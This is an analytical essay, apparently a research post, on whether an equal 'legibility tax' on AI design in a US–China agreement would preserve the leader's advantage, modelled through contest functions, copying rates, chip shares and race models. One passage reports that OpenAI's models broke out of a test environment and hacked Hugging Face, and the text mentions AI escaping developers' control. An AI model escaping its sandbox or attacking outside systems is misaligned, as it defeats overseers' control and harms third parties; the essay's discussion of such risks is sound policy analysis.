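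Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit battles under nearly ideal conditions, with no terrain to hide behind, full information, and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form fits better when the weaker side has places of refuge, when information is poor, or when the winner grows tired or distracted, because the loser may then keep something.

The difference form seems to suit two nuclear-armed states better than the ratio form. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to a rival that commits anything. But a country with missile submarines and no AI is unlikely to be helpless against one with a little AI. With *F* = 0 and *L* = 3.83, the difference form leaves the laggard a chance of about 2%, and a different choice of unit could make that chance larger.

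However, when both quantities grow tenfold a year, applying the difference form directly to effective compute implies that a state can go from slight favourite to almost certain winner within two years while its lead in months stays the same. Suppose the leader stays exactly seven months ahead. Its advantage grows from 2.83 units to 28.3 after a year, and its chance of prevailing rises from 94% to near certainty. A year earlier the advantage was 0.283 units and the chance was 57%, the same as after a tax of 10, because the tax sets both states back twelve months. The United States has been ahead by some months since 2023, and it is hard to see any such change in its power over China.

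### Why the scale of capability matters

The difference form becomes more plausible if capability grows more slowly than effective compute. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability, then capability follows the logarithm of effective compute. Dividing effective compute by *k* then subtracts ln *k* from each side's capability and leaves the difference unchanged. Replacing *L* and *F* with ln *L* and ln *F* in the difference form reduces it to the ratio form, *L* / (*L* + *F*), which again puts the leader at 79% with or without the tax.

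The choice between the two formulas therefore depends largely on whether power follows effective compute or its logarithm. Test scores seem to follow the logarithm more closely. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while effective compute has presumably grown exponentially. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a tax of 10 would lower each side's score by about 14 points, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

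But points on an index don't measure power directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete, and models this length as effective compute raised to an exponent. On that scale, a common tax preserves the ratio between the two sides but shrinks the difference. If the leader's systems can do 40-hour tasks and the laggard's can do 20-hour tasks, a tax that halves both lengths keeps the ratio at two to one but cuts the leader's advantage from 20 hours to 10. A general who cares whether AI can plan a whole operation without help might reasonably judge the lead by the difference in hours.

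Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective compute may produce linear or exponential growth in capability, or something in between.

Newspaper figures have the same ambiguity. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3% between the best Chinese and American models, the smallest on record. On an index like Epoch AI's, where leading models score around 150, 3% would be 4.5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. That would still be a lead, though a shorter one than most estimates give.

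Some recent models of AI rivalry assume from the start that an equal tax cancels out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. It describes safety as a tax on capability and uses a difference form, but it enters the capability gap as a single number that depends on computing power, research progress and the size of the economy. The gap and each state's chances are the same whether both states race or both pause, and the chances change only when one state pauses alone.

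Gan similarly gives each state the same share of strategic control in a mutual pause as in an all-out race. Both papers assume this to study other questions, such as how dangerous AI would have to be before a pause made sense, so neither is evidence that an equal tax would leave the balance of power unchanged.

### Strength that has nothing to do with AI

Even if the ratio form is right about AI, the tax cancels completely only if the contest depends on AI alone. The United States and China also have armies, factories, allies and nuclear weapons, and a legibility requirement would not change these.

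Suppose each state's other strengths are worth 1 unit, as much as the laggard's untaxed AI, and add to its AI. The leader then has 4.83 units against the laggard's 2, and the ratio form gives it a 71% chance. After a tax of 10, it has 1.383 units against 1.1, and its chance falls to 56%. It falls because the other strengths, which are equal in this example, count for more as AI shrinks.

| Common tax *k* | Leader's chance, ratio form | Leader's chance, difference form | Leader's chance, ratio form with equal strength outside AI |
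|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tax) | 79% | 94% | 71% |
| 3 | 79% | 72% | 63% |
| 10 | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| 100 | 79% | 51% | 51% |

A leader would gain from the tax if its lead outside AI were larger than its lead in AI. With *R* at 3.8, it would have to be nearly four times as strong as its rival outside AI, which the United States is not. The tax also cancels out if AI multiplies the value of a state's other forces, for instance by making every ship and factory a fixed percentage more effective for each doubling of effective compute. In practice, AI probably both adds to a state's other forces and multiplies their value.

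So when an equal tax doesn't cancel out, it usually hurts the leader more. An American negotiator would be right to treat an unchanged ratio as the best case. The agreement may still be good for the United States if it gains more in safety than it loses in its lead, but any assessment should count that loss.

### How much each state cares about its rival's strength

Besides a better chance of prevailing over its rival, a state wants AI to bring medicines, economic growth and better weather forecasts. The rival's tax does not make up for losing these other benefits.

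*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formula for the mixture. A state's security is its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's capability, where *ψ* (psi) is a rivalry coefficient. If *ψ* is 0, the state cares only about its own capability, and if *ψ* is 1, it cares only about the difference between the two. The paper uses the formula to argue that a state loses security if it slows down alone to make its AI safer, so competition drives both sides to spend as little on safety as they can.

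The claim that a shared cost matters less if security is relative is exactly right when capability is the logarithm of effective compute. A common tax then lowers each side's capability by ln *k*, so by the same formula the state's net loss is (1 − *ψ*) ln *k*. At *ψ* = 0.8, this is a fifth of the loss from paying the same tax alone, and at *ψ* = 1 it is zero.

If capability is proportional to effective compute, the claim fails for the leader. With *ψ* = 1 again, and 3.83 units for the leader against 1 for the laggard, a tax of 10 cuts the leader's security from 2.83 to 0.283 and raises the laggard's from −2.83 to −0.283. The laggard gains exactly what the leader loses. Caring more about relative position doesn't make the leader more willing to accept the tax, because the tax removes most of its lead.

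### The debate over relative gains

Scholars of international relations debated a more general version of this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Liberal institutionalists held that states could often cooperate without a government above them, especially with the help of international institutions. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood the realist view of why states hold back. On that view, a state may turn down an agreement that would benefit it because its partner would benefit more and might later use the advantage against it.

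Grieco's argument doesn't rule out a legibility agreement. If a common tax leaves the leader's share of power unchanged, the laggard makes no relative gain for the leader to fear. If power follows the difference form, the laggard gains a great deal and Grieco's objection applies fully. An American official who shared Grieco's outlook would therefore want to know the tax rate, whether China learned more from inspections than the United States did, and whether the two countries valued safety equally.

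States sometimes accept considerable burdens for a common benefit. Finke points out that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, accepted inspections that might otherwise have seemed expensive or intrusive, because they believed strongly in the danger. Without that belief, they might have insisted on a perfectly even division of gains.

In 1991 Duncan Snidal used a formal model to test the realist claim that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation. He found that it does when there are only two states, but much less when there are more. When two states compete only with each other, one's relative gain is the other's loss. With many rivals, a state that refuses a profitable deal because its partner would gain slightly more may fall behind the other states that are making deals.

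AI is close to Snidal's hard case, since the United States and China build most of the strongest systems. Adding more states would not necessarily help, because under different assumptions about how states compete, the fear of relative gains can still block agreements.

A high common tax is neutral only if every serious competitor accepts it. Hirshleifer's ratio form extends to any number of rivals by dividing each one's effective compute by the total. Suppose a third state has 0.5 units, half as much as the laggard, and stays outside the agreement. Before the tax, the leader has 72% of the total, the laggard 19% and the outsider 9%. If the other two accept a tax of 3, the outsider's share rises to 24%, well above the laggard's 16%. With a tax of 10, the outsider has 51%, more than the other two combined. The leader is still 3.8 times as strong as the laggard throughout, but both lose ground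 to the outsider.

Also in 1991, Robert Powell questioned whether states care about relative gains for their own sake. In his model, each state wants only to maximize its own gains, and a partner's larger gain matters when the partner could later use it to profit from force. If the winner of a war would lose more than it took, a state can let its partner gain more and still be better off. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) recommends Powell's articles for showing how much was unclear in a debate that looks obvious.

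Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid answering the realist case. He thought Powell's model was constructive but said it left out other reasons states might be sensitive to relative gains.

Even so, Powell's test is the most useful of the three for a legibility tax, because it gives a negotiator something to calculate. Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100, of which the leader already holds 60, and the leader would lose 30 by fighting, whatever the outcome. The leader gains by attacking only if its chance of taking everything is above 90%. Under the difference form, its chance is 94% without a tax, so it would attack. A common tax of 3 cuts that chance to 72%, so it would not. Under the ratio form, the chance is 79% with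 or without the tax, so the leader would not attack in either case and the agreement gives the laggard no extra protection.

Between nuclear powers, the losses from a fight would normally far exceed 30, so a moderate change in the odds should make little difference to either side. The exception would be an AI capability that let one state disable its rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, since that state could then use force with much smaller losses. If such a capability is within reach, a common tax delays it for both sides. The laggard would have more time to protect its missiles and submarines, and the leader would wait longer for an advantage it might not want to admit seeking.

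## Which side loses more

The United States and China would almost certainly lose different amounts from a legibility tax. They have different numbers of chips, different amounts of AI in use and different things to learn from each other. Some of these differences would make the leader lose more, and others the laggard. The two with the most evidence have opposite effects. The laggard can make up for lost progress by copying the leader, but the leader has several times as many chips with which to absorb the tax.

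### A tax that rises with capability

If the tax grows as systems become more capable, the leader faces a higher rate than the laggard. If *k* is 5 for the leader and 3 for the laggard, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the tax delays the leader by 8.4 months and the laggard by 5.7. The 2.7-month difference reduces a seven-month lead to about 4.3 months and the lead ratio from 3.8 to 2.3.

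However, the lead falls to 4.3 months only if the laggard's tax stays at 3. If the tax depends on capability alone, it will rise to 5 as the laggard approaches the leader's level. The laggard will then reach that level seven months after the leader did, just as it would have without an agreement. The ratio between them is still smaller than before, but the laggard takes longer to close the gap because both are progressing more slowly.

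The laggard's tax could stay permanently lower if the leader's rate is higher because it knows how to build better opaque systems. *k* compares a legible system with the best opaque one the same state could have built. If American companies have found an efficient opaque design and Chinese companies haven't, a ban takes away an advantage that only the United States had. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how far smaller developers can keep up with the frontier, assumes that better algorithms benefit everyone, but acknowledges that a company may keep some of them to itself. A legibility requirement would cancel any private advantage that depends on opacity. OpenAI's reported use of looping in Astra may be a small advantage of this kind.

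There is little evidence that the tax rises with capability, and the ParityTransformer's overhead fell as the model grew. If the tax were lower for larger systems, with *k* at 3 for the leader and 5 for the laggard, a seven-month lead would grow to 9.7 months.

### How much the laggard gains by copying

Part of the laggard's progress comes from the leader. Its researchers read the leader's papers, train models on the leader's outputs and hire people who know how the leader's systems work. This is diffusion, and Gan models it as one of two sources of the laggard's speed:

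laggard's speed = own research + *δ* × (*F* − *B*)

Here *F* is the leader's capability, *B* is the laggard's, and *δ* (delta) is the share of the gap between them that copying closes each month. The laggard's own research speeds up as its computing power grows and as its AI systems get better at helping with the work. Copying is fast when the gap is wide and stops when the laggard catches up.

Gan then asks how long the laggard would need to catch a leader that stopped completely. If own research runs at a constant speed *a* and the gap at the moment of the halt is *G*, the answer is

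catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG* / *a*

The ratio of the laggard's copying speed to the speed of its own research at the start is *u*. If *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 0.132 a month, copying initially supplies about 80% of the laggard's speed. A laggard that was keeping pace before the halt was six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. It closes the first half of the gap in just under four months, but the second half takes more than eight because by then it must discover most things for itself. In Gan's fuller version, in which research accelerates, copying supplies 81% of the laggard's initial progress.

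Gan calculated the 81% figure rather than measuring it, by working out how much copying would make a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The result is sensitive to the lag. In the constant-speed version, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time implies that copying accounts for 94% of the laggard's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

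Test scores give some support to the shape of the equation. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared how far developers trailed their best rival in each test category with how much their next models improved. For each extra point a developer trailed by, its next model improved by about 0.48 points more, and this relationship remained after controlling for each model's overall strength. But developers caught up mainly where they themselves were weak, not simply where a rival was unusually strong. That could mean they were copying or that weaknesses are easy to fix. The analysis also compares developers, not countries.

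If Gan is roughly right, slowing the leader slows the laggard too. Suppose only the leader halves its speed. In the constant-speed version, the gap narrows, leaving the laggard less to copy, until the laggard is also moving at half its former speed. It then stays about four and a half months behind instead of six.

A common tax would at first slow the leader much more than the laggard. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a lasting tax of 4 would halve the speed of each side's own research. The leader's progress would immediately slow by 50%. The laggard's would slow by only about 10% if the tax doesn't slow copying, because its own research was only a fifth of its progress. The capability gap would then shrink towards half its former size, and the laggard would slow as the gap narrowed. Eventually the laggard would be six months behind again,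 because it would have half as far to go and be moving half as fast. As with the difference form of the contest function, the leader's loss depends on whether it cares about its lead in months or in capability.

Inspection could do the leader more lasting harm than the tax. To show that its system is legible, a state has to let its rival see part of how it works, and an inspector who can follow a model's circuits may learn how to build a better one. If inspection doubled *δ* and nothing else changed, the lead would fall from six months to under four within half a year, and eventually to three. A 10% rise in *δ* would reduce the lead to about five and a half months. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, because the effect on *δ* would depend on what the inspectors were allowed to see and take home.

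The leader would also learn from the laggard's systems, but probably less, because it has already solved most of the problems the laggard is working on.

This danger would matter less if the laggard could already get what it wanted without inspections. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it overnight by stealing model weights, copying algorithmic secrets or training on American models' outputs. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) likewise holds that most advances in one country soon reach the other. An American official who believed this would see few secrets left to protect from inspectors. But one of these channels may be closing. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American laboratories moved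 in November to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. Inspections would become more valuable to China as that effort succeeds.

### Whether the side with fewer chips loses more

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Parrack puts the ratio at about nine to one, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts it at roughly seven to one. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China has about 15% of the world's AI compute and countries other than the United States and China have 10%, which would leave the United States with about 75%, or five times China's share.

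Estimates for single sites and companies fit this picture. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They conclude that the site has as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

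A tax that multiplies everyone's needs by *k* doesn't change these ratios. The side with fewer chips loses more only if it must do some fixed amount of work regardless of the tax, such as keeping up in research. Parrack supposes that China uses half its compute for research. If China has 1 unit in total, it uses 0.5 for research and has 0.5 left for running AI in its economy and armed forces. The United States can match that research with 0.5 of its 9 units and has 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China.

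Suppose a legibility tax of 1.5 applies to research and both states want to keep their old pace. Each uses 0.75 units of compute on research, which leaves China with 0.25 and the United States with 8.25, or 33 times as much. At a tax of 2, China has nothing left to run its systems on, while the United States still has 8 units. A modest tax can therefore take away most of a chip-poor state's usable AI, even though the ratio of total compute stays at nine to one.

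China wouldn't have to respond this way. It could accept slower research and keep more of its chips for running models. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a reason to expect something like it: a chip shortage affects a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A government can gather enough chips for one large model by taking them from other users. A legibility tax might then make China's best model only slightly worse but greatly reduce the number of Chinese hospitals, factories and military units that could run it.

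Replacing the lost compute would also cost China more. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay around 60% more for compute than they would without sanctions. With a tax of 3, a developer needs two extra chips for each one it has. If an American company spends $2 million on those extra chips, a Chinese company would spend about $3.2 million for the same computing power, assuming both would pay equal prices without sanctions.

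The leader also has more spare compute, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total supply because they have taken a larger share of it. American companies could meet part of the tax the same way, but only until there are no more chips to take over from other users. They are already short of chips, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that every chip exported to a competitor such as China is one fewer for American companies and allies. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its chips across companies. A state that can order its companies to do this may find spare capacity faster than one that can't.

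Much of China's computing power also depends on decisions in Washington. Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relays a South China Morning Post estimate that China is using foreign data centre capacity equivalent to a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times the capacity of the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

The American government has moved to restrict this supply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or whose ultimate parent is. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the aim is to stop Chinese users from getting around existing export controls by renting chips in other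 countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, so nobody yet knows how many licences the bureau will grant or how much of the rented compute China will lose. If China loses most of it, a legibility tax would take effect when China was least able to absorb it.

These estimates also cast doubt on Gan's figure of 81% for the share of the laggard's progress that comes from copying. At equal capability, Gan's laggard does its own research at 13% of the leader's speed. Under the square-root assumption, that speed would take only 1.7% of the leader's compute, but China has between a tenth and a fifth. Gan also reports versions in which the laggard is still six months behind but does more of its own research. At 27% of the leader's speed, copying supplies 61% of the laggard's progress, and it catches a halted leader in 9.1 months. At 42%, copying supplies 41%, and catching up takes 7.6 months.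 China's measured share of compute fits these versions better, which suggests that copying supplies about half of its progress. A laggard that relies less on copying loses more when a tax slows its own research.

### Arriving later at a decisive capability

A common tax would also delay any capability that would let the leader disable its rival's defences. The leader could lose its lead during that delay, for example if a spy stole its best model or a war cut off its supply of chips. If the chance of such a loss is 2% a month, the leader has an 11% chance of losing its lead during a delay of 5.7 months (*k* = 3) and a 22% chance during a delay of 12 months (*k* = 10).

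The leader's loss from delay looks largest to people who think one capability would settle the contest. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that every month of lead will matter. His argument concerns a technology that nobody has yet used in war. If power instead grows gradually with capability, a leader that arrives a few months later loses little more than a few months of benefits.

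Which side loses more also depends on whether a state gains from being ahead at any moment or only from finishing first. In one of Gan's examples, the leader waits through a 36-month pause while the laggard secretly carries on. The laggard passes the leader but then has nobody to copy and slows down. The leader restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. A leader that cared only about finishing first could accept losing much of its lead along the way, though Gan assumes a slow laggard, which makes this result look safer than it probably is.

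A high enough threshold could hurt the laggard more. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown, cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of performance, but the largest investors still tend to reach new capabilities first because every developer also gets more performance from its budget. A legibility tax would work in reverse, so fewer developers could reach any given level. If a decisive system would need a million chips when opaque and three million when legible, the tax would delay the United States but might put the system beyond China's reach for as long as export controls held.

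### Replacing systems already in use

An agreement that covered only new systems would leave the old ones running, including any that a rival had reason to fear. If it also covered existing systems, each state would have to replace its opaque ones, and the state with more of them would have more work.

Parrack estimates that the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China if their models were equally good. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, each uses half to run AI, and legible replacements need 1.2 times as much compute. To provide the same services, the United States would need another 0.9 units, nearly as much as China's total, and China would need another 0.1. The increase is 10% of each country's total compute, but it is nine times larger for the United States in chips and money.

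Replacing opaque systems would take more than chips. A bank or an air force would also have to test each replacement and retrain its staff, and it might have to work without the old system in the meantime. A cyber-defence unit that switched off an opaque system before the replacement was ready would be exposed for weeks or months. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this burden for either country. It would presumably be heavier for the country that relies more on AI, which the gap in compute suggests is the United States.

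The loss also depends on which design the agreement requires and when the two states sign. If reasoning had to stay in text, companies would have to replace very little today, since most leading models already reason in text, but they would have to replace much more if they spent the next two years building opaque reasoning into their products. If the agreement required sparse networks, they would have to replace nearly everything at once.

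China would have a different problem with its open-weight models, because it can't recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded. Bresnick (2026) writes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps these models spread. Their foreign users would not be obliged to switch to a legible version.

### Countries and developers outside the agreement

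Anyone who doesn't sign avoids the tax and would gain on both signatories. For now, most outsiders are too far behind for this to matter much. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the two countries account for nearly all of the compute used to train frontier models, though the database doesn't include every model.

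The AI Futures Project's shares show how large a tax would change that. If all the other countries pooled their 10% of the world's compute and had equally good algorithms, they would draw level with a compliant China at a tax of 1.5 and with a compliant United States at 7.5. But they won't pool it, and a single country with a fifth of that compute would draw level with China only at 7.5 and with the United States only at 37.5. On these figures China, the laggard, has more to fear from outsiders because its lead over them is much smaller. Several of the most capable outsiders, such as Britain, France and Japan, are also American allies, so their gains would worry China more than the United States.

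Open-weight developers appear more threatening, because they are only months behind. At tenfold annual growth, an untaxed developer four months behind would draw level with a compliant leader at a tax of only 2.2. But these developers stay close in large part by copying the leaders, which they can't do once they reach the front. They would then have to rely on their own researchers and chips, and Epoch AI describes many of them as having little compute compared with the frontier companies. The strongest open-weight developers also include Chinese companies, which an agreement would bind if China signed. The larger risk may be that someone outside the agreement takes a public model such as Kimi-K3 and keeps training it without any limit on opaque reasoning.

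The United States has some means of limiting this, while China has few. Many outsiders need American chips, and the November rule added licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers. Washington could in principle make legible design a condition of a licence. Beijing would have to rely on Washington to restrain the outsiders, because China's main chip designer produces a small fraction of what Nvidia does.

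The table gives the direction and approximate size of each asymmetry. The figures in months assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year, except those for copying and inspection, which use the constant-speed version of Gan's model.

| Asymmetry | Who loses more | Rough size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rises with capability | Leader | With taxes of 5 and 3, a seven-month lead falls to 4.3 months, or stays at seven if the laggard's tax rises as it advances | Weak: little evidence that the tax rises |
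| Laggard copies the leader | Leader, at first | A common tax of 4 cuts the leader's speed by 50% and the laggard's by about 10% | Moderate that copying matters; weak on how much |
| Inspection reveals methods | Leader | A six-month lead falls to 5.5 months if copying becomes 10% faster, or to three if it doubles | Weak: no such inspections have taken place |
| Fewer chips | Laggard | A tax of 1.5 on research raises the American advantage in remaining compute from 17 to 33 times | Strong on the chip gap; weak on how China would respond |
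| Later arrival at a decisive capability | Leader, unless the threshold is beyond the laggard's reach | A wait of 5.7 months at *k* = 3, or 12 months at *k* = 10 | Weak: nobody has shown that such a threshold exists |
| Replacing opaque systems in use | Leader | Perhaps nine times as much extra compute, plus testing and disruption | Weak: no published cost estimates |
| Outsiders pay no tax | Both, but the laggard sooner | Other countries combined match China at *k* = 1.5 and the United States at *k* = 7.5 | Moderate on compute shares; weak on whether outsiders would cooperate |

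## Whether a leading state would accept

A leading state has reason to sign a legibility agreement if the reduction in shared danger and the benefit of binding the laggard together outweigh the advantage it loses and the burden of inspection, including any secrets the laggard's inspectors learn. Shared danger covers anything that would hurt both sides, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

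An agreement benefits the leader by binding the laggard, since the leader could adopt legible designs without one. At tenfold yearly growth, if a leader seven months ahead took on a tax of 3 alone, its lead would shrink to about 1.3 months. If both states took on the tax, the lead would stay at seven months.

### Putting numbers on the condition

How much danger the agreement must remove depends on how bad the leader thinks losing would be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called this enmity in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, enmity (*e*) runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

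Let *p* be the chance of a disaster and *W* the leader's chance of prevailing if there is no disaster. On a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0, the leader can expect

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*(1 − *W*))

The leader should sign if the agreement raises this number by more than the cost of inspection.

In the earlier example, where both states are equally strong outside AI, the leader's chance of prevailing was 71% without a tax, 63% with a tax of 3 and 56% with a tax of 10. The table shows how much the agreement must reduce the danger for the leader to gain from signing, leaving out the cost of inspection.

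| Danger without an agreement | Enmity *e* | Danger must fall below, if *k* = 3 | Danger must fall below, if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 10% | No reduction is enough |
| 20% | 0.5 | 16% | 12% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 18% | 17% |
| 5% | 1 | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5% | No reduction is enough |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3% | 1% |

An American official who puts the danger at 20% and thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a disaster should accept a tax of 3 if it brings the danger below 16%. If inspections cost a further 0.02 on the same scale, the danger has to fall below 14%. An official who puts the danger at 5% and sees a Chinese victory as no better than a disaster should refuse the tax with or without the inspection cost, even if the agreement made AI perfectly safe.

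The leader should accept the tax if it leaves the odds of prevailing unchanged and the reduction in danger is worth more than the inspections cost. The odds stay the same when power depends only on the ratio of the rivals' effective compute. The decision then depends on how much danger a legibility agreement would remove, which nobody has measured. Making a dangerous system readable reduces the danger only if someone reads it correctly and acts on what they find.

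When enmity is high, the size of a possible disaster can stop affecting states' decisions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which each player regards coming second as infinitely bad. The players then deploy their systems as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premises behind such models, arguing that governments may overestimate what they would gain by winning and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. On that view, the 71% in the example is too favorable to the leader, because part of its lead disappears once the rival responds.

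### When the laggard cuts corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the laggard can win by choosing anything below *s* − Δ, which gives it a chance of almost *s* − Δ of a safe victory. If it stays behind instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to it of the leader winning safely. Cutting corners therefore pays for the laggard when

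*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ / *e*

To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ / *e*, unless that is more than 1. With Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. The laggard loses, but the leader has to go down to 0.6 because the laggard is willing to drop to 0.3.

If an agreement held both teams to full safety, the leader would still win, because it would keep its 0.3 lead, and the danger would be gone. The leader's expected result would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the laggard's from 0.3 to 0.5. This is the best theoretical argument for a leader to accept an equal burden, since it loses nothing by not racing. The argument holds only if the legibility requirement makes the systems safer and the leader can be sure that the laggard is complying.

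The model also shows why a leader would worry that an agreement might later collapse. If inspections had narrowed its lead from 0.3 to 0.2 by then, the leader would return to the race with a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster.

Real races are less predictable than the one in the example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which a state weighs its power against the risk of catastrophe, with the uncertainty of a patent race, in which a laggard may get lucky and win. If the laggard in the example won one time in five with its safety level of 0.3, and neither side changed its choice, the danger would rise from 40% to 46%. The leader can't remove the danger from a laggard's win by being careful itself, so it has more reason to want to bind the laggard.

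Some evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that lagging participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. They were playing a game, though, and governments may behave differently because they have advisers, budgets and much more to lose.

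Inspections also show each side how capable the other is, which may or may not make a race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that danger increased as teams learned more about one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later modelled the same kind of uncertainty between states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a contrary result by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms under a common risk of disaster to keep to a slower pace. Timing may explain the difference. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can't reward a rival for holding back, whereas firms that choose their pace over time can do so, but only if they can see the restraint. A treaty that lasted for years would be more like Fudenberg and Koh's case.

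### When the lead is shrinking

A leader that expects its lead to shrink should compare the agreement with its expected future position, not its current one. Suppose that without an agreement its lead would fall from seven months to three, which in the example with equal strength outside AI would cut its chance of prevailing from 71% to 58%. An agreement that taxed both sides by 3 and held the lead at seven months would leave that chance at 63%, so the leader should sign even if it sees no danger in AI.

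However, a legibility requirement doesn't keep the lead at seven months. If the lead fell to three months, the same tax would cut the leader's chance to 54%. Inspections might also speed up the laggard's copying. A leader with a shrinking lead therefore has good reason to want limits that fix the ratio between the two sides. A legibility requirement on its own would help only if the laggard was gaining through opaque designs that the agreement banned.

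The American lead may not be shrinking. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in its effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne. An administration that believes this will expect its lead to grow.

### When the leader fears its own systems

The leader may also fear what its own companies are building. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he expects future systems with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously.

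A leader that fears its own systems has a reason to build legible ones even without a treaty, but it needs the treaty to avoid losing its lead while it does so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Gan's versions of the same calculation gave between 7.6 and 12 months.

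Kokotajlo thinks the most effective way to slow China may be for the United States to slow down alone, because so much Chinese progress comes from American progress. As a first step, he suggests requiring American companies to spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and 20% on research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50%. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then deal with China.

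If he is right, binding the laggard is worth less than the comparison of seven months with 1.3 suggests, because the laggard would slow down even without an agreement. But a laggard that copies the leader doesn't have to adopt the same design. If American companies gave up opaque reasoning unilaterally, Chinese companies could keep copying everything else and add opaque reasoning themselves.

A leader that would choose some legibility anyway also loses less by signing. If American companies already accept a tax of 1.5 because they want to monitor their own models, an agreement with a tax of 3 doubles their compute needs instead of tripling them. But a company that falls behind in a close race will be tempted to drop its voluntary tax. Conversely, *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that developers who no longer have to race have no reason to rush towards unreadable chains of thought.

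### Plan A and its concession to China

Kokotajlo's own proposal is much broader than a legibility requirement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this path rather than predicting it, and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%.

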